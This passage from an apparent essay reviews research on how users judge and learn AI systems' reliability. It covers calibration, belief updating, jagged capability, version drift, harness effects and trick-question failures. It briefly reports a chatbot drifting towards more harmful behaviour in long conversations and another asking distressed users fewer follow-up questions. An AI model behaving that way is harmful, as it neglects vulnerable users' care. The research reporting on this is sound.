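A system can also contain useful information about its reliability that its answers do not convey. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and researchers can use these as a measure of its internal confidence, but users normally see only the wording of the answer.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how well models' internal confidence and people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The study had 301 participants and used three language models (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). Participants read a question and the model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates,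 which is only a little better than guessing.

Participants also thought the answers were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may have contributed, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and people used to a more reliable chatbot could reasonably have expected better.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording. An answer might begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. It might also come with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants trusted answers more when the wording was more confident or the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

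Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases in which the two already matched, such as an answer that began "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation from existing responses, so it is less certain how people would respond to a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence.

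Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and better wording did not make their answers more accurate. It helped them see when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't know the right answer either. Across these experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. A warning would have helped them more if they could have left the question blank or asked an expert.

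### Using confidence to choose what to check

The two proposals work better together, because a user with limited time can use the system's confidence to pick out the results most likely to be wrong and check those. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and a user has time to check 30 results and catches every error among them. If she picks the 30 at random, she can expect to find 6 of the 20 errors.

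She would do better with a confidence score. The estimates here assume, as in the earlier calculation, that the scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.75, close to that of the models' internal confidence in the Steyvers study, she would find about 12 errors by checking the 30 answers with the lowest scores. If she chose the 30 by her own impression of the answers, with an AUROC of 0.59, she would find about 8.

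If she used the model's internal confidence to choose which results to check, 8 of the 100 would still be wrong. To leave only 3 errors, she would have to check about 60 results this way, compared with 85 if she chose at random.

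## How far experience corrects users' beliefs

Whether users can decide for themselves which tasks to give an AI system depends partly on how much they learn from using it. Workers in the assembly-line game learned the simple weaknesses of Marvin, the game's AI, with practice, but Marvin did only one job. A chatbot does many, and a user who has learned how well it writes letters still has to learn how well it translates or adds numbers.

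### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 American adults worked with an AI assistant on three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task (7,200 rounds in all), with the tasks in random order. In every round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

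Participants carried part of their estimate from one task to the next. Those whose final estimate on one task was 10 points higher began the next task about 3 or 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method. Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as a mistake, because the assistant's accuracy on grammar was unrelated to its accuracy with pictures. Outside the laboratory, some carryover is sensible, since a model that is better than its predecessor at one task is often better at others too.

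Much of the 3 or 4 points may reflect differences between people rather than what they had just seen, since an optimist will give high estimates both at the end of one task and at the start of the next. Participants who were more inclined to trust automation began every task with higher expectations, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point scale. Those who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire also began higher, though by less. When the researchers compared each participant only with herself, the carryover shrank to 0.4 points per 10 and was not statistically significant. But that comparison tends to understate carryover, because someone who happens to start her second task with unusually high expectations will often still have them at the end, then return to her usual level for the third.

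The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test of whether experience with one task affects expectations of the next, and it shows a modest effect. For every 10 points by which the AI had been more accurate on the previous task, participants began the next one expecting its accuracy to be about 0.9 points higher. Someone who came to travel planning from the picture questions would therefore expect the AI's accuracy to be about 5 points higher than someone who came from grammar would.

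### One update by hand

Participants also learned within each task, but slowly. Biswas and colleagues measured the speed of this learning with a Beta-Binomial model, a standard way to revise an estimated success rate. The model treats a person's starting belief as if it were a record of past successes and failures.

Suppose a user thinks the AI has a 60% chance of being right, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen it succeed six times and fail four times. If its next answer is wrong, the record becomes 6 successes in 11, so her estimate should fall to 54.5%. If the answer is right, the record becomes 7 in 11, and her estimate should rise to 63.6%. In general:

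change in estimate = (f − m)/(n + t)

Here f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the estimate before the answer, n is the number of imagined past answers (ten in this example) and t is the number of real answers so far, including the latest.

The researchers calculated n for each participant by asking, before each task, what she would believe if the next answer was right and what she would believe if it was wrong. Participants then changed their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only 47% to 52% as much as they should have under the model. At half the model's rate, the user in the example would lower her estimate after a wrong answer to about 57% instead of 54.5%.

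The difference grows over ten rounds of grammar. She sees three right answers and seven wrong ones, which brings the record to 9 in 20, so her estimate should fall to 45%. If it moves only half as far, it ends at 52.5%, and she still thinks the AI is more likely to be right than wrong, although it is right only 30% of the time. Her estimate would fall to 50% after about 5 answers with full updates and about 20 with half-sized ones.

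The real shortfall may be smaller than half, because people answer hypothetical questions imprecisely, and random errors in their answers would make them seem to learn more slowly than they did.

Beliefs about the AI in turn affected delegation. In the analysis that included both beliefs and self-confidence, a participant who would otherwise let the AI answer half the time would do so about 55% of the time if she thought the AI 10 points more likely to be right, and about 46% of the time if she felt 10 points more confident in herself. Slow learning therefore has a limited effect on any one task. The user whose belief ends at 52.5% instead of 45% would delegate about 4 more grammar questions in every 100.

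### Expecting an AI's abilities to go together

Ten rounds are too few to show whether slow learners eventually correct their beliefs. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, gave people more to learn from. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the workers then saw both true scores. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic, so that differences between estimates for AI and human partners would reflect what people thought of AI.

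Workers who never saw the scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, compared with 0.8 more for a human partner. Workers who did see the scores changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but the estimates levelled off before becoming accurate. At the end, workers still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person. Those with a weak AI partner expected it to score about the same as themselves, although such partners scored about 3 questions fewer than the average worker.

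Workers' beliefs about particular topics matter more for task scoping. Workers noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others. Kelly and colleagues predicted workers' estimates more accurately with a statistical model that gave the partner a separate ability for each topic than with one that gave it a single ability. But workers expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, even after seeing scores with similar patterns for both. When a weak AI did worse than they expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics. They had already been underestimating it at mathematics and video games, so their first experience of the AI made those estimates less accurate.

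By the end, each worker had seen four scores per topic, covering 48 questions, but their estimates for different topics were still too close together. With only four scores per topic, it is sensible to move each estimate somewhat towards the overall average, but workers did this more for AI partners than for human ones. They expected an AI's knowledge to be more uniform than a person's, which complicates the idea that people judge AI as they would judge a person.

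The experiment used language models that are now several generations old, and the workers saw only the AI's scores, not its answers. They might have learned more about its weaknesses by reading its wrong answers.

### A bridge with uneven spans

People in both experiments did not make full use of the evidence they had. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans asks how a user who did would fare.

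He imagines tasks laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each has a correct numerical answer, and the answers drift at random along the line, so the further apart two tasks are, the less the answer to one reveals about the other. The system knows the exact answer at some scattered points, which Gans calls knowledge points. For any task in the gap between two of them, it draws a straight line between the two known answers. If the gap has length X and task x lies at distance s from one end, the system's expected squared error is:

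σ²(x) = s(X − s)/X

The error is zero at each knowledge point and rises to X/4 in the middle of a gap of length X. It averages X/6 over the gap, so both the peak and the average error grow with the gap's length.

A user who delegates task x receives:

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q

She receives 0 if she does not delegate, and she gains by delegating only where the error σ²(x) is below q. This threshold is lower when mistakes do more harm.

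Gans illustrates the model with a bridge. The pylons are knowledge points, and the planks between them sag more over longer spans. Spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone who walks across spends only 20% of her walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Gans supposes she would accept an average of up to 6 metres, which corresponds to q = 1. His formulas then give the following payoffs, averaged over all tasks.

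| Calculation | Payoff per task |
|---|---|
| A test that counts every span equally | +0.17 |
| The user delegates every task | −0.13 |
| The user delegates only where the error is below q | +0.24 |

The test results suggest that the system is worth using for every task, but a user who delegated everything to it would be worse off than if she had never used it. If she knew where the pylons were, she could delegate every task on the short spans and those within about 1.2 metres of a pylon on the long ones. These make up 43% of her tasks, and delegating only these would gain her more than the test results indicated she would gain by delegating everything.

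If the developer doubles the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 metre and 4 metres. Both are safer, but one is still four times as long as the other, and the user still spends 80% of her walk on the longer kind. Gans concludes that better systems can be just as jagged as their predecessors. But a user whose q stays at 1 can now delegate everything, because the error never rises above 1, even in the middle of a 4-metre span. The jaggedness matters again if she moves on to work where she can tolerate only half as much error, because every figure in the table is then the same as before. Users who give each better system riskier work will have to keep looking for the boundary.

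It also matters where the developer adds knowledge. A new pylon in the middle of an 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, and the walker's average falls from 6.8 metres to 3.6. Putting the pylon in the middle of a 2-metre span instead lowers her average only to 6.6. A test that counts every span equally scores the two improvements the same, so it gives the developer no reason to choose the more useful one.

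These results assume that tasks arrive evenly along the line. If people mostly bring common tasks, and developers have trained their systems most heavily on those, a smaller share of tasks will fall in long gaps than the model predicts.

### How quickly a user could find the gaps

Real users can't see the pylons. They have to delegate tasks and check the results, each of which also reveals something about similar tasks. Gans has his user test the system wherever she is least certain about it. After an initial phase of t₀ checks, her greatest remaining uncertainty about the system's error at any task is at most:

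4vγ/(t − t₀)

Here t is the total number of checks, v is the random noise in a single check, and γ is the most she could learn about the system's reliability from t checks. If there is a lot to learn, γ keeps growing with more checks, and her uncertainty falls slowly.

How much there is to learn depends on how many ways tasks can differ and how abruptly reliability changes between them. For one kind of rough landscape that the model covers, halving this limit takes about 4 times as many checks if tasks differ in one respect, 32 times as many if they differ in four, and 1,000 times as many if they differ in nine. A shopkeeper who has her chatbot translate invoices from one supplier, always in the same format, is near the easy end of this range, while someone who asks a chatbot for whatever comes to mind is nearer the hard end.

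The formula gives the most uncertainty that can remain, so it guarantees that a user who tests systematically will learn at least this fast. It does not rule out faster learning, although Gans calls it a speed limit on mastery. The model optimistically assumes that she checks every result and seeks out the tasks she is least sure of, which someone with a deadline has little reason to do. It also assumes that she revises her beliefs as much as the evidence warrants, whereas participants in the Biswas experiment revised theirs about half as much.

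### Tasks that users stop trying

In the model, a cautious user delegates a task only if her estimate of the system's error plus a safety margin is no more than q. She then sees results only for the tasks she delegates, so she doesn't find out if the system improves at the others. Gans calls this the abstention trap.

Experience corrects too much trust in an AI system more easily than too little. A user who trusts a system too much keeps giving it tasks and has at least a chance of noticing its mistakes. A shopkeeper who still works out her sales tax by hand because she distrusts the system's arithmetic would not notice if a later version got every total right, so she may go on distrusting it.

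She can still discover improvements in tasks close to her usual ones. If the chatbot's translations of short emails become noticeably better, she has some reason to try it on longer ones, and if those go well, she may try a contract.

Gans's proof of the trap depends on two assumptions. The first is that updates never make the system worse at any task. If they can, the shopkeeper has good reason to be cautious about a new version. The second is that users learn nothing from one task about tasks beyond a certain distance from it. Laboratory evidence suggests that people generalise more widely. Kelly and colleagues found that workers revised their estimates for all four topics together. A run of excellent translations might therefore tempt the shopkeeper to try the chatbot on sales tax again. That would get her out of the trap if the chatbot had improved, but she would be just as tempted if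 it were still bad at tax.

### Workers who save effort

Employees may delegate too much even when they know how reliable a system is. On the original bridge, delegating every task loses 0.13 per task compared with doing the work by hand, so an employer would prefer that nobody delegated. But working by hand takes effort. If avoiding that effort is worth 0.2 per task to the employee, delegating leaves her 0.07 better off. Gans calls this over-delegation. More experience with the system would not change her choice, because she already knows how reliable it is.

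Her manager may be mistaken. If he relied on the test that counts every span equally, he would expect the system to gain the company 0.17 per task and might require everyone to use it.

The argument assumes that the company gets nothing from the effort she saves. If she puts that effort into other useful work, some of this delegation is worthwhile for the company too.

Long use may also change the employee. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who delegates more whenever the AI's work is better than her own, and whose skill fades when she does not practise. Over time, she nearly always moves towards either being highly skilled and delegating nothing or losing her skill and delegating everything. With the default settings, where the AI's skill is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a person who starts out equally skilled drifts towards delegating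 everything if she initially delegates slightly more than a third of her tasks, and towards delegating nothing if she initially delegates slightly less.

The user judges the AI's average performance correctly throughout, but her own performance gets worse. Her ability to catch the AI's mistakes would probably decline too, since the Stall Catchers players who were best at the task rejected the most wrong recommendations. Huang and Vishnoi derive their result mathematically and do not test it on real users.

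### When experience teaches faster

Gans models a user who learns alone. In an office where colleagues write down which requests failed, a newcomer can start from all their results, as long as everyone uses the same version of the AI for similar work. By the same formula, if 50 people pooled their checks, the limit on remaining uncertainty would fall to about a seventh of its original size when tasks differ in one respect, but only to about two-thirds when they differ in nine. Shared notes are therefore most useful for narrow work, which is already easier to learn alone.

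Repetition helps for the same reason. Gans points out that users can quickly build a set of dependable prompts for structured work but struggle to do so for open-ended work. Users can also move a task closer to a knowledge point by rewording it, adding background or breaking it into parts. The StarCraft players similarly kept the helper out of situations where it failed.

Clear and quick feedback also helps. In the formula, halving the noise in a user's checks can halve their remaining uncertainty. But such feedback may not be enough. Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every round, and Kelly and colleagues showed most workers the true scores after every set, yet beliefs in both experiments lagged behind the evidence.

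### Months of real use

Someone who uses a chatbot every day sees far more of its work in a few months than anyone saw in these experiments. That might make up for slow learning, depending on why people learn slowly. Suppose the user who started at 60% kept working with the grammar assistant, which is right 30% of the time. If she is just slow to learn, her estimate will eventually get close to 30%. If she always moves half as far as all the evidence warrants, it will settle near 45%. Ten rounds per task are too few to tell which is happening. The workers' estimates in the trivia experiment did level off too early, but that experiment had only 16 sets of questions.

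There is little evidence here about longer periods. He, Shorrer and Xia found that people with more experience of generative AI were no better at predicting its choices, but their study compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned. Biswas and colleagues cite *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, a 2025 study of logistics experts' long-term work with an AI planning system. A planning system does one kind of job repeatedly, so its users are better placed to learn its limits than people who use a chatbot for many kinds of task.

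A direct test would ask the same people, every few weeks, to predict how a chatbot will do on a fixed set of their own tasks, and would then run those tasks to check the predictions. If the developer replaced the model during the study, a wrong prediction could mean either that the user had learned nothing or that she had accurately learned what the old version could do.

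## Whether the capability boundary stays the same across versions and contexts

An update can make a user's correct understanding of a system's limits out of date, even if it makes the system more accurate overall. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. She keeps trusting its predictions for them because nobody has told her about the change.

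### Updates that break what users trust

Bansal and colleagues tested this in the assembly-line game with Marvin. Halfway through 150 rounds, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed mistakes. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it was now wrong only about small blue squares. These workers did better after the update. For others, Marvin also began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right. They did worse than workers who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

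The researchers measure this with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

An update that introduces no new mistakes scores 1. Suppose the old Marvin is right about 80 of every 100 objects, and a worker knows which 80 and accepts its answers only for those. As before, accepting a right answer earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one costs 16. Update A corrects 5 of the 20 mistakes and adds none. Update B corrects all 20 but gets wrong 10 objects that the old version got right.

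| | Accuracy | Compatibility | Earnings per 100 objects if she keeps her old rule | Earnings once she has learned the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 80% | – | 320 cents | 320 cents |
| Update A | 85% | 1.00 | 320 cents | 340 cents |
| Update B | 90% | 0.88 | 120 cents | 360 cents |

Update B is the most accurate and, in the long run, the most profitable. But a user who needs 50 objects to learn the new pattern could lose 100 cents while learning it and would need another 250 objects to earn that back. If the developer released another update like B before then, she would have done better with the version she started with.

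Not every new mistake affects every user. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version still gets right everything that the old version got right and the user trusted it to do. If an update makes the shopkeeper's chatbot worse at sales tax, she is unaffected because she calculates the tax by hand.

Ordinary training does little to stop an updated model from making new mistakes. The researchers trained one set of models on 200 examples and a second set on 5,000, to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The second set was always better at telling cases apart, but its models got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases that the old ones had got right (compatibility scores of 0.76 to 0.40). Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures may overstate how many new mistakes a typical update introduces.

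Their remedy is to penalise new mistakes more heavily during training:

L_c = L + λD

L is the usual penalty for mistakes, D is the same penalty counted only on examples that the old version got right, and λ sets how much extra weight those examples get. At first, raising λ improved compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility made the model less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 13% on average, but the gain varied widely and was under 4% for some users.

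A developer could instead tell users what has changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is always practical, because updates can be frequent and the changes are often impossible to summarise in a way people can understand.

### What happened to GPT-4

These experiments used systems with one narrow job. The best-known evidence on chatbots comes from older models. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on tasks that included saying whether a number was prime and counting the "happy numbers" in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

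| Share of correct answers | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or not | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

Anyone who had learned in March to give such questions to GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5 would have been using the worse model for them by June. But GPT-4 improved at questions that required combining several facts. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou as saying that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

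Part of the explanation is that GPT-4 stopped following the instruction to think step by step. In March, that instruction raised its accuracy at identifying primes from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it made almost no difference, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version called nearly every number composite (not prime), so it was right about half the time, because half the numbers were composite.

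Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied to an early version of the study that had tested only prime numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They gave the models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that neither version could do the task and that GPT-4 had only switched from one guess to the other.

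Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the March version still did far better. The choice of numbers may explain the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March version could recognise those as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. The March version could probably spot easy composites but not test whether a number was prime.

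Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that a change in a model's behaviour is not a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat for the same model. Cheaper adjustments afterwards change how the model responds, and can bring out or suppress an ability. A user might therefore recover a seemingly lost skill by rewording the prompt.

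They also accept that the effect on users can be much the same. If an update breaks the wording the shopkeeper uses to ask for translations, the chatbot no longer does the task reliably for her. Another wording that would work is little use to her if she doesn't know it.

More recent studies have found changes in how chatbots treat people, which is separate from how accurate they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so customers can't tell from the name alone whether they are still using the same model. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as their conversations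 continued over four weeks. The accumulated conversation history might explain this, so it is weaker evidence that the model changed.

### How long "it can't do this" stays true

A belief that AI can't do something may now be out of date within a few months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading AI model scored 0.50%, on a scale that compares models with a human baseline. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

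The test's designers did not foresee this either. They expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. When allowed to keep its earlier reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, so the result does not show that Astra can handle open-ended work.

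Models have improved more slowly at reading clock faces. ClockBench is a test with 180 specially drawn clocks. At its launch, the best of 11 models answered 13.3% of questions correctly, compared with 89.1% for people, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL leads a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, with 39.4%. By April 2026 the best model was GPT-5.4 at 50.6%, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026).

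A user who decided in March that AI was very bad at unfamiliar puzzle games would have been wrong by September, but a decision at ClockBench's launch not to rely on AI for reading clocks would still have been sensible the following April. Users could not have predicted from the tasks themselves which belief would last longer.

The clock failures follow a pattern that a user could learn. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels, and much less accurately when it stops short, as an hour hand usually does. The same should apply to pressure gauges and speedometers. A factory could use that rule to decide which dials to let an AI system read, though it would have to recheck the rule with each new model.

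### The same model in different software

A model's capabilities also depend on its harness, the software that controls its inputs, memory and tools. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% on the same games in a different harness.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's models the same simple setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's scores also varied with the amount of reasoning the testers allowed.

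| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal in the standard harness, where a little reasoning gave worse results than none. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so a user could not have identified the stronger setup by its cost.

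OpenAI had already argued that the standard conditions understated its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise old moves instead of losing them. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it says that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both use these settings. If so, users of those products would underestimate the model if they relied on the lower figure. Someone who uses the same model through another company's product could overestimate it by relying on the higher figure, because that product may not have the settings turned on.

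Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. A reader would have concluded that the new model scored about thirteen times as high as the old one, but in the standard harness it scored about eight times as high.

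Tools can change the result too. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote programs to solve mazes and predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Users of the same product also don't all get the same model. OpenAI planned to offer Astra on ChatGPT's paid plans, so someone on the free plan who read about its scores could not expect the same performance from her own chatbot. Models that share a name can perform differently too. On the ClockBench leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, which reasons for longer, scored 11.1%.

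### The car-wash question

The chatbots told an engineer to walk to the repair shop, which would have left his car at home. Researchers have since studied this question closely. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich tried a version of it, asking 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. When each model was asked once, 42 said to walk. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said to drive.

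Wunderlich then asked each model ten times. Five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. Perplexity's Sonar had answered correctly on the single try but failed all ten repeats, while another model had failed at first and then got six of the ten right. A user who tries a task once could easily misjudge whether the model can do it reliably.

Performance also appeared to fall between versions in the ten-run results. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Wunderlich's employer, Opper, presents the failures as a reason to give models better context, and it sells software for doing that. But anyone can repeat the test, and other researchers have found similar failures.

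*The Model Says Walk* (2026) looked at why models fail. Six of the seven models it tested favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Removing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had a smaller and less consistent effect. The models apparently applied a learned rule that people walk short distances, regardless of whether walking served the goal.

The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving in all six wordings. In Wunderlich's test, the same model was right only once in ten tries. OpenAI publishes this model for anyone to download, so an unannounced update is unlikely to explain the difference. The tests differed in distance (100 metres and 50) and in method. One measured how strongly the model leaned towards each answer, while the other made it choose and give its reasoning. People who had read only one of these studies would have formed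 opposite beliefs about this model, depending on which one they read.

Instructions can have just as large an effect. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. With no instructions, the model never answered correctly. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised its success rate to 30%. Telling it to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action raised the rate to 85%, and combining everything raised it to 100%.

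*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same technique on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The technique worked in all 100 trials when used on its own, but when it was placed inside two longer sets of instructions of the kind that commercial products use, it worked in 0 of 20 trials with one set and 6 of 20 with the other. People who use a chatbot inside another company's app usually can't see those instructions, so they can't tell whether a technique that worked elsewhere will work there.

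Some newer models still have the problem. In a later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a May update to an independent series of tests, found that most systems still failed. But GPT-5.5 answered correctly in a smaller poll by Opper.

A correct answer to the car-wash question doesn't show that a model will handle similar questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 requests that each contain a hidden impossibility among distracting numbers, such as refuelling an electric car at a petrol station or carrying water in a slotted spoon. A model passed only if it pointed out the problem and did not go ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the requests, and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 44.5%, although it had answered the car-wash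 question correctly ten times out of ten for Wunderlich.

Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that had fooled a model, so the scores do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. They also found that models often had the relevant knowledge and could explain the impossibility when asked about it directly, without the surrounding task. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour, but here the same version of a model responds differently depending on how it is asked.

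OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The newest models seem to have no published results on either the car-wash question or ClockBench, so the failures described here may be out of date.

### A boundary without a sharp edge

The car wash question was not clearly inside or outside the capability boundary of the 15 models that sometimes got it right. For many tasks, a model's chance of success declines gradually as the work gets harder, so a user who can accept more failures can delegate harder tasks.

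METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's capability boundary by task length, meaning how long a task would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. If its success rate follows a logistic curve, a standard S-shaped curve, against the logarithm of task length, the two figures fix the rest:

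| Success rate the user needs | Longest task she can delegate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 98% | about 40 seconds |

Someone who reads that this model "can do one-hour tasks" and delegates a day's worth of them will find that half fail. The lower rows are rough estimates, because few tests contain enough very short tasks to measure how often a model fails on them. Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Many models get the car-wash question wrong, though it takes a person only a few seconds.

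A gradual decline in reliability also means that an update helps some users more than others, depending on the reliability they need. If the model's horizons double, a user who needs 80% reliability can delegate tasks of up to 24 minutes instead of 12. A user who needs 98% can delegate tasks only about 40 seconds longer than before, and might reasonably conclude that nothing has changed.

### The case for stability

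Some of the apparent change is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version of a model the same questions again, its answers contradicted the earlier ones 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A changed answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has changed. ChatLog, an earlier project that tracked ChatGPT over time, found mostly shifts of under 5% on common tests.

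Performance on some kinds of task has also improved from version to version without an obvious setback. OpenAI's successive models scored 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. Wu and colleagues divided their impossible requests into four types, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each did better on all four than the versions before them. Users of those products who believed the old version could do such a task could usually have safely kept that belief about the new one.

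Progress was less steady elsewhere. DeepSeek's V4 Pro passed 14.4% of Wu's requests, compared with 23.8% for the company's older R1. The best ClockBench score has risen each time, but different companies' models set those records, so a user who stays with one company's product may not benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 came last in the AI Index's comparison.

A new version can also score higher on average and still make new mistakes, as update B did in the Marvin example. To rule that out, a developer would have to publish the share of the old version's successes that the new one repeats, and none of these results include it. The clearest reversals so far involve narrow tasks, such as testing for primes or answering one trick question. That may mean broad skills are more stable, or only that researchers find reversals more easily when they ask the same narrow question many times.

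Businesses can avoid some changes by building on a fixed version of a model, though in 2023 OpenAI kept such versions available for only a few months. People who use a chatbot through its website usually have to accept updates, but they can still test for compatibility on a small scale. For example, the shopkeeper could save 20 emails that her chatbot translated correctly and have it translate them again after each update. She would probably notice a large drop in accuracy, but could easily miss a slight one with so few emails.

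## Whether users act on the limits they know

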